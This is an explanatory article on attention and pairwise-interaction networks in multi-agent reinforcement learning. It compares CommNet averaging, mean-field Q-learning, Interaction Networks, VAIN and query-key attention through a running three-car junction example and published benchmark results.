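# Attention and pairwise-interaction architectures in multi-agent reinforcement learning

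## What do these networks have to represent, and what are they made of?

Attention and pairwise-interaction architectures are neural networks for multi-agent reinforcement learning, used when each agent's best action depends on what some of the others see or do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. The multi-agent version puts several learners in the same environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction, or army units in a strategy game. Some of these networks choose the actions and others only help with training, but they have much the same parts. The network turns each agent's information into a vector, called an embedding, and then combines the other agents' embeddings into a summary for that agent. CommNet, a 2016 design, takes a plain average of the embeddings,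 whereas attention takes a weighted average using weights that the network computes.

### The multi-agent problem

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model of a cooperative problem, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At every step, each agent i picks an action a_i, and these actions together form the joint action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action. It gives each agent an observation o_i, which contains only part of the information about the state, and gives the whole team a single reward. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general model in which each agent has its own reward function, so the agents may compete as well as cooperate.

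An agent aims to maximise its expected return. The return is the sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. A single observation can omit relevant information from earlier steps, so an agent should in general act on its history h_i, which contains its observations and actions so far.

According to *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), partial observation makes a problem hard only when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated warehouse. Robot A can fetch either of two shelves, and the right choice depends on where robot B is. If A observes only its own position and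 the shelves, it can't tell where B is and will sometimes choose badly.

We can compare designs with a smaller example. Car 1 is nearing a junction, car 2 is on the crossing road, and car 3 is elsewhere. Each car sends 1 if it is moving into a junction and 0 otherwise.

| | Car 2 (crossing road) sends | Car 3 (elsewhere) sends | Car 1 should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 1 | 0 | brake |
| Scene B | 0 | 1 | drive on |

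In scene B a car is indeed entering a junction, but it is not car 1's junction.

### Actors, critics and who sees what

The network that chooses an agent's action is its actor, or policy. It takes in what the agent has and puts out a probability for each action. Many methods train the actor with the help of a second network, the critic, which estimates expected return. The critic may estimate the action value Q(h, a), the return to expect if the agents with joint history h take joint action a now and follow their policies from then on, or it may estimate V(h), which leaves the current action open. After each step the algorithm computes an error:

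δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward received plus the discounted value of the state the agents reached, minus the value the critic predicted. The update makes the action just taken more probable if δ is positive, meaning the result was better than predicted, and less probable if δ is negative. The same error is used to correct the critic. Other methods have no actor and instead learn Q and take the action with the highest Q.

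For a team, that last step gets expensive. Eight agents with five actions each have 5^8 = 390,625 joint actions to compare. Value factorisation avoids the comparison by assuming that the team's Q splits into a term for each agent. In its simplest form, value decomposition networks, the split is a plain sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Because the joint value is a sum with one term per agent, each agent can maximise its own term separately, and the eight agents compare 40 numbers in total. Amato points out that a single Q_i is not an estimate of anybody's return, since training only pushes the sum towards the team's return. The sum is exact when the agents do not affect one another. None of its terms depends on two agents' actions together, and coordination graphs add terms that do.

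The sum is also an example of centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent has to act on its own information. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the dominant paradigm in cooperative work. In actor-critic methods, the critic receives every agent's information, while each actor receives only its own agent's, and the critic is no longer needed once training ends. Where agents have different rewards, each can have its own critic, as in MADDPG, which Amato (2024) describes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. Centralised and purely local critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions, and they often perform similarly in experiments.

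If car 1's actor receives nothing from the other cars on the road, no critic can make up for the missing information. To use each other's information while acting, agents need a communication channel or a central policy that reads all the observations and chooses every agent's action. If communication were free, instant and noiseless, agents should in theory share every observation at every step, as Amato also reports. This doesn't settle what a network should do with all those observations.

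### Two simple designs

The simplest approach is to use independent controllers, which apply a network to each agent's own input and ignore the other agents' inputs. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) use this as a baseline in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, which introduced CommNet. They acknowledge that it handles agents joining and leaving well, but it cannot coordinate them. In the three-car example, car 1's own input is the same in both scenes, so its output is also the same and is wrong in one of them.

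Independent learning has a second problem, during training. From any one agent's point of view the others are part of the environment, and that part keeps changing because they are learning as well. Standard algorithms assume that the environment's rules stay put, and independent Q-learning may never settle. Still, it would be a mistake to write the approach off. Amato reports that an independent version of PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, does about as well on the usual benchmarks as the version with a centralised critic. (Some of the credit probably belongs to the benchmarks, of which more below.)

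The opposite design concatenates everyone's inputs into one long vector and feeds it to an ordinary network that outputs actions for all the agents. This can solve the three-car example, because the messages are (1, 0) in scene A and (0, 1) in scene B. But each weight in such a network belongs to a position in the vector. If the same cars are listed in a different order, the crossing car's message lands in a position where the network has not yet learned to use it. Eight agents can be listed in 40,320 orders. The input size is also fixed, so a network built for eight agents cannot take a ninth.

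The vector also grows with the team. Xu and colleagues measured this on a task in which agents must spread out over landmarks. They compared a concatenating policy with one that adds an average over the team to each agent's own embedding. Both policies had three layers of the same hidden width.

| Agents | Parameters, concatenated inputs | Parameters, own embedding plus team average |
|---|---|---|
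| 4 | 10,900 | 11,650 |
| 5 | 13,530 | 12,040 |
| 8 | 23,720 | 13,190 |

The averaging network also earned more reward at every team size. Input size grows faster with critics, as Iqbal and Sha note of MADDPG. If each of N agents has its own critic that takes in the observations and actions of all N agents, the total input grows with the square of N.

Seeing more of the other agents' observations does not reliably help, either. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the concatenating and independent controllers on a simulated junction with up to ten cars, counting a run as a failure if any two cars collided within 40 steps. With a feedforward network, the concatenating controller failed 12.5% of the time and the independent one 20.6%. With a simple recurrent network, the concatenating controller failed more often, 34.8% of the time against 19.5%, but its results varied so much between training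 runs (a standard deviation of nearly 20 points) that the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The common template

Most of the designs in this field sit between those extremes, and one formula covers them:

output_i = θ( φ(x_i), Σ_j w(x_i, x_j) ψ(x_j) )

Here x_i is agent i's input, which includes its observation, perhaps its history, and in a critic usually its action. The function φ turns that input into the agent's own embedding. For each other agent j, ψ turns x_j into a message vector, and w gives a single number that weights this message for agent i. The sum over the other agents yields one vector whose length doesn't depend on how many there are. The function θ combines this vector with the agent's own embedding to output action probabilities in an actor or an estimate of return in a critic.

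CommNet fits the template with w = 1/(N−1) for every pair, so the sum is a mean. Iqbal and Sha's critic computes w by comparing the two agents' embeddings. In that case w(x_i, x_j) is shorthand, because attention normalizes the weights to sum to 1, so the weight on one agent also depends on the scores of all the others.

The functions w and ψ encode a design's assumptions about whose information matters. A constant w treats all other agents as equally relevant, while a w that drops to zero beyond a certain distance assumes that only neighbours matter. A learned w assumes that one agent's relevance to another can be determined from their two embeddings alone. Because ψ takes only x_j as input, agent j contributes the same content to every receiver, and only its weight varies. A general pairwise interaction function removes this restriction by replacing the product of w and ψ with a network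 that takes both embeddings and outputs a vector. This network must run once for every ordered pair, or 56 times for eight agents, whereas ψ runs eight times.

Does adding everything up throw information away? In principle it need not. Xu and colleagues build on a theorem from *Deep Sets*, a 2017 paper by Manzil Zaheer and colleagues. For a fixed number of inputs, any function that ignores their order can be approximated as closely as one likes by summing a suitable transformation of each input and then transforming the sum. So even equal weights could do, if ψ were rich enough and its message vectors long enough. The theorem gives no help with how long is long enough, or with whether training will find the right functions, and those are the points on which real designs differ. The three-car example makes the squeeze as tight as possible by allowing one number per message. Writing m_2 and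 m_3 for the numbers that cars 2 and 3 send, car 1 receives

w(x_1, x_2) m_2 + w(x_1, x_3) m_3

and has to get from that, and from its own embedding, to braking in scene A and driving on in scene B.

### Swapping two agents

The template's advantage over concatenation is permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the agents in the input reorders the outputs in the same way without otherwise changing them. For two agents, an equivariant network that maps the inputs (x_1, x_2) to the outputs (y_1, y_2) must map (x_2, x_1) to (y_2, y_1).

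A concatenating network can fail to be equivariant. Suppose its outputs are (2x_1 + x_2, 3x_2). The input (1, 0) gives (2, 0), so swapping the agents should give (0, 2), but the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3). If the second output is instead 2x_2 + x_1, both agents follow the same rule and the network is equivariant, with (1, 0) giving (2, 1) and (0, 1) giving (1, 2). The template is equivariant because every agent uses the same θ, φ, w and ψ, and a sum is the same in any order.

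Transformer policies, which apply attention to a list of agents, can easily lose equivariance by accident. They often add a vector to each input that marks its place in the list or the agent's identity. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that if this vector belongs to the slot, moving an agent to another slot changes its embedding and breaks equivariance. Such markers are still useful, because an equivariant network must give identical outputs to agents with identical inputs. Two robots that see exactly the same thing get the same action probabilities, even when the team needs them to do different things. Adding an index to each agent's own input lets the network tell them apart, and it preserves equivariance as long as the index travels with the agent when the list changes.

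Scenes A and B have the cars in the same positions but with their messages swapped, so neither scene is a reordering of the other, and an equivariant network can respond to them differently. Relabelling the cars would move their positions along with their messages, and car 1 should then behave as before.

### The benchmarks

The experiments repeatedly use two families of test problems. The multi-agent particle environments are simple two-dimensional worlds where point-like agents move and signal to one another, with tasks such as covering a set of landmarks without colliding. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one army unit in the video game StarCraft II, and the team fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI. Its successor, SMACv2, randomizes the team's units and starting positions in every episode.

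Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 because the best methods were close to winning every fight on SMAC, and because many of those fights required little observation. They trained policies that could see only the time step and the agent's own number. These policies did as well as ones with normal observations on some maps, and failed to learn to play well on only four. A good score on the original SMAC is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned whose information matters. The particle tasks need similar care because agents in the standard versions often already see everyone's position and velocity. Xu and colleagues hid this information about the other agents in their landmark experiments.

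## What can an agent learn from the average of the others' messages?

In CommNet, each agent gives the other agents' messages equal weight. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it for teams whose members share one reward and can send each other vectors of numbers before they act. All the agents run copies of the same network, and they learn during training what to send.

### How CommNet computes an action

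An encoder r first turns agent j's observation s_j into a hidden vector, h_j^0 = r(s_j). A module f^i, usually a layer or two, then updates that vector:

h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^i, c_j^i)

Here i counts the updates, and c_j^i is the communication vector, which is the average of the other agents' hidden vectors:

c_j^{i+1} = (1/(N−1)) Σ_{k≠j} h_k^{i+1}

After K updates, a decoder turns h_j^K into a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The communication vector normally starts at zero, so the first update uses only the agent's own observation. The feedforward versions used K = 2, so the others' information can reach the action through only one round of communication.

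The messages are continuous and an average is differentiable, so the training signal for car 1's action can flow back through the average into the networks of cars 2 and 3. It shifts their messages in the direction that would have helped car 1 choose. Nobody has to specify a protocol or give each message its own reward.

If f^i is a single layer, the update is h_j^{i+1} = σ(H h_j^i + C c_j^i), where H and C are matrices of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Stacking the hidden vectors of three cars gives one larger layer with this weight matrix:

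| | from car 1 | from car 2 | from car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to car 1 | H | C/2 | C/2 |
| to car 2 | C/2 | H | C/2 |
| to car 3 | C/2 | C/2 | H |

A fourth car adds a row and a column and changes C/2 to C/3, but it adds no new weights, so one trained CommNet can run with varying numbers of agents.

*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proves that an ordinary layer with fixed weights is permutation equivariant if and only if all the diagonal entries of its weight matrix are equal and all the off-diagonal entries are equal. (The proof is for one number per agent. With vectors, the entries become matrices.) For example, swapping cars 2 and 3 in the list must not change car 1's output, so car 1 has to put the same weights on both. To treat the two cars differently, car 1 needs weights that depend on what the vectors contain, as they do in attention.

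Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe three variants. The local version averages only over agents within a certain range. Another feeds the original encoding h_j^0 into every later update, so the agent's own observation stays available. The recurrent version uses the same module at every time step and carries the hidden vector from one step to the next, so agents exchange one round of messages per step and can join or leave at any time.

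### What the average loses

In the three-car example, car 1 receives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in scene A, where the crossing car is entering, and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 in scene B, where car 3 is entering. Its own input is also the same in both scenes, so it cannot brake in one and drive on in the other. More communication rounds don't help as long as each hidden vector is only this one number. Cars 2 and 3 swap numbers between the scenes, and since they apply the same f, their updated numbers still have the same average in both.

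The local version solves this case if car 3 is out of range, because car 1 then receives 1 in scene A and 0 in scene B. But whose information counts now depends on the radius the designer chose, and the same confusion returns when an irrelevant car comes within range.

The relevant message gets harder to detect in the average as the number of cars grows. Suppose nine irrelevant cars send 0 and the one on the crossing road sends 1. The average is 0.1, and car 1 has to decide whether to brake from the difference between 0.1 and 0. A network could learn to magnify that difference if the irrelevant cars always sent exactly 0, but in practice their messages vary. If those variations are independent, the noise they add to the average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of cars, while the relevant car's contribution shrinks as one over the number itself. With a hundred cars, the ratio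 of the relevant message to the noise is about a tenth of what it is with one.

An average also loses how many messages went into it. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that a mean preserves the proportions of the elements in a collection but not their number. For example, the average is the same whether one car out of two is entering or five out of ten. An agent that knows the team size can easily recover the sum by multiplying the average by the number of messages.

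### Richer messages

CommNet's messages are much wider than one number. Suppose each car sends two numbers, the first for entering the crossing-road junction and the second for entering the other one. In scene A, car 2 sends (1, 0) and car 3 sends (0, 0), so car 1 receives (0.5, 0). In scene B, it receives (0, 0.5). Car 1 can now tell the scenes apart without unequal weights, because the messages carry information about position and route.

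The *Deep Sets* theorem about sums makes this argument general. When the inputs come from a countable collection, the result is exact and not just an approximation. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function, meaning one that ignores the order of its inputs, can take the form

f(x_1, …, x_n) = θ( ψ(x_1) + … + ψ(x_n) )

for a suitable ψ and θ. The proof is a coding trick. Number all the possible inputs, and let input number c send the single value 4^−c. The sum is then a number whose base-4 digits record exactly which inputs were present, provided none appears twice, and θ can read them off. In the junction, entering from the crossing road could be 0.25 and entering elsewhere 0.0625, with 0 for a car that waits. Car 1 would receive a sum of 0.25 in scene A, 0.0625 in scene B and 0.3125 if both cars entered, so even one number per message is enough.

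A neural network cannot be expected to learn codes like this. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, showed that for some functions on sets of rational numbers, any one-number code ψ must be discontinuous at every point, whereas neural networks compute continuous functions. If ψ and θ must be continuous and each input is a real number, the sum needs at least n entries to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function of n inputs, and n entries are enough. For two inputs, ψ(x) = (x, x²) works. If the summed vector is (8, 34), the inputs must have been 3 and 5. The inputs 2 and 6 also add up to 8, for example, but their squares add up to 40. The maximum is one of the functions that cannot be represented with fewer than n entries, and a driver needs something like it to find the nearest car about to cross.

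Some functions need a much narrower summed vector. A mean needs only a couple of entries whatever the number of inputs, and Wagstaff and colleagues expect redundancy in real data to reduce the required width too. They trained networks of this form to output the median of a set of numbers, with 500 runs for each setting. Widening the summed vector reduced the error until it reached a certain width. That width rose roughly in proportion to the size of the set, n, but stayed below n, since the networks only had to estimate medians for the kinds of data they had trained on. A network that is wide enough may still fail to learn a good ψ.

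Training sometimes finds an encoding in which different sets of messages rarely have the same average. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) gave each agent one of two labels, drawn from a larger pool, and rewarded it for saying how many other agents had the same label. With three agents, eight labels and messages of four numbers, agents using CommNet, which averages messages, used only two of the four numbers. Along the sequence of labels, one number grew roughly exponentially and the other roughly logarithmically, so the eight messages lay along a curve. The average of two messages is the midpoint between them. On a straight line many pairs share a midpoint, as 1 and 3 do with 0 and 4, but on a suitable curve they rarely do. Only two pairs of labels ended up with nearly the same average.

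In the larger experiments, with messages of 16 numbers, averaging matched or beat an attention encoder in every setting. With three agents and 24 labels, averaging earned 0.993 of the maximum reward and attention earned 0.847. With 24 agents and three labels, both did badly, with averaging at 0.381 and attention at 0.363. The task suits an average because every message matters for the count, so there are no irrelevant agents to filter out. The attention encoder also has extra weights to learn. Vanneste and colleagues nevertheless found the result surprising.

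Irrelevant inputs can reverse the ranking of average and attention pooling. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) measured how far a pooled vector lies from the vectors that matter for the task. The best weights are 1/k on each of the k relevant vectors and 0 on the rest. Averaging all the vectors gives the same result only if there are no irrelevant vectors or if the irrelevant ones have the same average as the relevant ones. In a chase game, Brothers trained a predator to catch three randomly moving prey and added more and more obstacles that had no effect. The final reward fell by 77.4% with average pooling and by 50.9% with attention pooling.

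The pooled vectors there came from one agent's own observations, not from messages, though the arithmetic is the same. Brothers also deliberately kept the networks narrow, because wider hidden vectors make the choice of pooling matter less. That fits the theory above, and it means the 77.4% should not be taken as typical of how much averaging hurts. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) compared learned attention weights with uniform ones and found that the uniform version learned more slowly.

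### The 2016 experiments

Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tested CommNet on a game that agents cannot win without communicating. In each round, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers. An agent sees only its own ID number, and the team's reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. With reinforcement learning, CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers on average and independent agents pulled 59%. When trained on correct answers instead, CommNet agents reached 99% and independent agents stayed at 59%. Five agents choosing at random would average about 67%, so the independent agents did worse than chance. Comparing against them slightly overstates CommNet's advantage, which is still large.

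The game also shows how much information an average can carry. In training, each agent's target was the lever matching its rank among the five IDs, so it had to find out how many of the other four IDs were lower. If one entry of each message is 1 when the sender's ID is below 100 and 0 otherwise, the average of that entry is the share of the other agents with IDs below 100. Each message has 128 entries, enough for many such thresholds. The trained agents' hidden vectors varied smoothly with their IDs, which suggests that they were sending something of this kind.

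The traffic junction task became a standard test for learned communication. Cars enter a 14 × 14 grid from four directions, and each follows one of three routes through a four-way junction. At every step a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. The team loses 10 points for each collision and 0.01 points per car for every step since that car arrived, which discourages cars from waiting. A car sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, but it can send messages to all the others. Its input includes its ID, location and route, so its messages can include them too.

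This table gives each controller's failure rate (the percentage of 40-step runs with a collision) as a mean and standard deviation over five trainings. The discrete controller sends symbols instead of vectors, and the LSTM is a recurrent network designed to remember over longer periods.

| | Independent | Concatenated inputs | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
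| Simple recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

CommNet had the lowest failure rate with every type of module, and its results varied least between runs. Even when the cars could not see each other, it avoided collisions in about 90% of runs.

CommNet's advantage was much smaller on a harder version, with four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid and up to 20 cars instead of ten. There CommNet failed 22.5% of the time and independent controllers 26.9%, with standard deviations of about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both used the simple recurrent module. With that module, CommNet had cut failures by about 60% on the single junction, but here it cut them by 16%. Averaging messages only from nearby cars lowered the failure rate only to 21.1%. Dilution could explain the smaller advantage,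 since most cars on a four-junction map are irrelevant to any one driver, but the hard version also has more routes and longer trips, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Researchers later used the traffic junction to test designs in which receivers weight the messages, including TarMAC. Other work, such as Yedid Hoshen's 2017 paper on VAIN, compared CommNet directly with learned weights.

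Sukhbaatar and colleagues also found that the cars had learned to send messages close to zero most of the time, even when the hidden vectors behind them were not. The remaining messages fell into clusters. In runs with just two cars, some clusters appeared only when the sender was at a particular spot, and they coincided with the other car braking. The cars had also learned a right of way in which cars from the left never yielded.

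Near-zero messages partly solve dilution, since a car with nothing to report adds almost nothing to the sum. They don't help in scene B, because car 3 is entering a junction and the cars there need that information. Car 3 sends the same message to every car, so it can't send a large message to the cars at the junction and a near-zero one to car 1.

The last reinforcement learning test was a battle on a 15 × 15 grid, where five learning agents fought five scripted bots that shared vision with one another. With the feedforward module, CommNet won 44.5% of battles, compared with 34.2% for independent controllers. With the LSTM, it won 49.5%, compared with 44.3%. CommNet's results had standard deviations of 12 to 13 points over five runs, so the LSTM comparison is very weak evidence of an advantage. The gap was clearer when the agents could see a 5 × 5 area. CommNet then won 73.0% and independent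 controllers 60.5%, and both results varied by only a couple of points.

### Averaging actions instead of messages

Mean-field reinforcement learning also uses an average, but of the other agents' actions, and makes that average an input to the action value Q. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field model replaces the many forces on a particle with their average effect. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) wanted to train hundreds of agents, too many for a Q that takes every agent's action as a separate input.

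They start by assuming that agent j's action value is an average over its n neighbours, with one term for each neighbour k:

Q_j(s, a) = (1/n) Σ_k Q_j(s, a_j, a_k)

Here s is the state, and each action is a vector with a 1 in the place of the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. The average of the neighbours' vectors, ā_j, therefore lists the share of neighbours taking each action. Write each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation, a_k = ā_j + δ_k, and expand Q_j around the average:

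Q_j(s, a_j, a_k) = Q_j(s, a_j, ā_j) + ∇Q_j · δ_k + ½ R_k

R_k collects the second-order terms. The deviations from an average sum to zero, so when we average over the neighbours the middle term disappears, leaving

Q_j(s, a) = Q_j(s, a_j, ā_j) + (1/2n) Σ_k R_k ≈ Q_j(s, a_j, ā_j)

However many neighbours there are, Q now needs only the state, the agent's own action and one average.

If the gradient of Q_j changes at a rate of at most M, then each remainder R_k lies between −2M and 2M, and the total error of the approximation is at most M. This bound doesn't shrink as neighbours are added, but Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders tend to cancel when the neighbours are alike and close by.

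With discrete actions, however, the expansion need not introduce any error. For a given state and own action, the pairwise Q_j is a list of numbers, one for each action a neighbour might take, and averaging over the neighbours is the same as weighting that list by the shares in ā_j. If driving on is worth −10 against a car that enters and 0 against one that waits, two entering cars and one waiting car give −20/3 whether we average the three values or weight the two possible values by their shares. The more restrictive assumption is the initial one, that every neighbour counts equally and through the same function. In the three-car example, half of the other cars enter in both scenes, so ā_1 is the same in both. Q receives the cars' positions in the state but not which of them entered, so mean-field Q-learning fails on the example, as CommNet does with one-number messages.

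When only the share of neighbours taking each action matters, an agent can use a much smaller Q-table. Yang and colleagues give a toy game on a grid in which each agent points up or down and earns a higher reward when more of its four neighbours point the same way. A full Q-table for one agent needs 2^5 = 32 entries, while the mean-field table needs 10, for two actions and five possible shares of neighbours pointing up.

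Each agent chooses its action using the average of its neighbours' actions, but the neighbours' choices depend on averages that include its own action. The algorithm handles this circular dependence by iterating. Each agent samples an action using the previous average, then updates its policy using the average of the new actions. Yang and colleagues proved that the Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

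The proof makes the strong assumption that every one-step game that comes up in training has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point, although the paper reports that learning seemed to converge without this. The steps of the proof also fit together awkwardly, because one lemma needs the policies to stay fairly random for the averages to settle, while another assumption makes the randomness fade to nothing.

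In the first experiment in "Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning", each agent picked a number from 0 to 9, and the reward depended on how close the total came to a target. All the methods did well with 100 agents, but with 500 and 1,000 only the mean-field methods learned. A version of MADDPG was among those that failed. This task is close to the ideal case for an average because each agent affects the reward only through the total. The paper also reproduces a simulation of the Ising model, a standard physical model of magnetism, on a 20 × 20 grid.

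The most demanding test was a battle with 64 agents on each side. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, which did far better than mean-field actor-critic. So in that game the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as knowing the neighbours' average action.

Later theory specifies more precisely when such averages are safe. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) assumes that agents are statistically interchangeable and only weakly affect one another. Under these conditions, the error from replacing the population by its distribution shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. Evaluating every pairwise interaction takes on the order of N² operations per step, while using a few averages takes on the order of N. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) shows that the stability condition that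 keeps errors small for identical agents is not enough when agents differ, and adds conditions on how much behaviour can vary with an agent's type.

*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that Yang and colleagues' average also leaves out the neighbours' states, whereas the mean-field games studied in mathematics include both states and actions. Car 1 would learn that half the other cars are entering a junction, but not which ones.

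One remedy is to average each type of neighbour separately. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sorts neighbours into types and gives Q one mean action for each. Car 1 could then tell the two scenes apart if the chosen types included "on the crossing road". *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) instead uses a learned attention module to select the important neighbours and averages only their actions.

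## How does a network score the relation between two agents?

Averaging one-number messages cannot distinguish scene A from scene B. To treat the crossing car and the irrelevant car differently, the network has to compute something from each pair of agents. The most thorough way is to run a whole network on every pair. Designs that use less computation compute one number per pair, called the score, and use it to scale a message vector that each sender computes only once.

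### A whole network for every pair

Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, used the thorough approach to predict how physical objects move. Their relation network takes the states of a receiver and a sender, along with any attributes of their relation, such as the stiffness of a spring between them. It outputs a vector that represents the sender's effect on the receiver. The model adds up all the effects on each receiver, and a second network combines the sum with the receiver's own state to predict its next velocity. In the notation of the common template:

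output_i = θ( φ(x_i), Σ_{j≠i} ψ(x_i, x_j) )

Because ψ takes both agents as input, it can output 1 when the sender is entering the receiver's junction and 0 otherwise. Car 1 then receives 1 in scene A and 0 in scene B, and any irrelevant cars add only zeros. But the design assumes that agents affect one another in pairs and that these effects add up. A third agent can change how two others affect each other, which a later section covers.

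Battaglia and colleagues tested the model on simulations of bodies attracting one another by gravity, balls bouncing in a box, and a string of masses falling onto an obstacle. This table gives the mean squared error of the predicted velocities.

| | Gravity | Balls | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume constant velocity | 82 | 0.074 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary network | 79 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Interaction Network without pair effects | 76 | 0.074 | 0.017 |
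| Interaction Network | 0.25 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |

The ordinary network, which received all the objects in one long vector, barely improved on assuming constant velocity. The same was true of the Interaction Network without its pair effects. The full model also worked on systems of sizes it had not trained on. After training on six gravitating bodies, it had an error of 7.8 on twelve, compared with 5.2 for a model trained on twelve and 166 for constant velocity. On three bodies it did better than a model trained on three. However, gravity is a sum of pair effects, so this test fits the network's assumptions unusually well.

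The drawback is the amount of computation. The relation network had four hidden layers of 150 units and ran once for every ordered pair, so 100 agents would need 9,900 runs per step. Most of those runs may be unnecessary. In the bouncing-ball simulation, each ball collided on fewer than 1% of the steps, but the model still evaluated every pair at every step. Battaglia and colleagues suggested that future versions should skip pairs with negligible effects.

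### A strength and a message

Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, proposed a cheaper approximation. VAIN, short for Vertex Attention Interaction Network, runs an encoder once per agent. The encoder outputs a message vector ψ(x_j) and a short attention vector a_j, which had ten entries in Hoshen's experiments. VAIN then replaces the pair network with a product:

ψ(x_i, x_j) ≈ exp(−‖a_i − a_j‖²) ψ(x_j)

The exponential is the strength of the interaction. It equals 1 when the two attention vectors are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In effect, training gives similar attention vectors to agents that matter to each other.

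Suppose cars 1 and 2 both have the attention vector (1, 0) because they are nearing the same junction, and car 3 has (0, 1). The squared distance from car 1's vector is 0 for car 2 and 2 for car 3, so the strengths are e^0 = 1 and e^−2 ≈ 0.135. Car 1 receives 1 in scene A and 0.135 in scene B.

This product is more restrictive than a pair network in two ways. First, the strength is symmetric, since the distance from a_i to a_j is also the distance from a_j to a_i. That suits two cars nearing the same junction, but it's a poor fit for one car following another, where the driver behind has to react to the car in front but the driver in front can mostly ignore the car behind.

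The other restriction, which comes from the common template, is that a message's content depends only on its sender. Suppose car 1 needs the shortest time until its path crosses another car's. That time depends on both cars' speeds and positions, and a pair network can compute it for each other car before summing. A car using VAIN can process the messages further in θ, but only after they have been summed. Query–key and additive attention have the same restriction because they also multiply a strength by a message that depends only on the sender.

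### From distances to queries and keys

VAIN can add up the scaled messages directly or normalise the strengths first with a softmax. A softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights sum to 1. If the score for sender j is s_j, then

weight_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

VAIN's scores are −‖a_i − a_j‖². Expanding the square gives

‖a_i − a_j‖² = ‖a_i‖² + ‖a_j‖² − 2 a_i·a_j

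For vectors of length 1, this is 2 − 2 a_i·a_j, so the kernel is e^−2 · exp(2 a_i·a_j). The factor e^−2 is the same for every sender and cancels when we divide by the total:

softmax_j(−‖a_i − a_j‖²) = softmax_j(2 a_i·a_j)

For unit vectors, scoring by distance is the same as scoring by inner product. For other lengths, the receiver's term ‖a_i‖² still cancels because it is the same for every sender, but the sender's term ‖a_j‖² remains and lowers the scores of senders with long vectors. An exercise in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this fact to implement distance-based attention, which needs only the squared lengths of the senders' vectors in addition to the inner products.

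In the three-car example, the scores 2 a_1·a_j are 2 for car 2 and 0 for car 3. Since e² = 7.389 and e⁰ = 1, the attention weights are 7.389/8.389 = 0.881 and 1/8.389 = 0.119. Car 1 receives 0.881 in scene A and 0.119 in scene B. These values distinguish the two scenes, whereas the plain average was 0.5 in both.

Most later attention networks use two vectors per agent where VAIN uses one. They compute a query q_i = W_q h_i from the receiver's embedding and a key k_j = W_k h_j from the sender's, where W_q and W_k are learned matrices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, used the score

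s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d

where d is the length of the queries and keys. They suspected that without the division the inner products would become too large to train well. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical score is therefore around 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores gives one of them a weight of 0.9997. At that point, small changes to the scores hardly change the weights, so training gets almost no signal from them.

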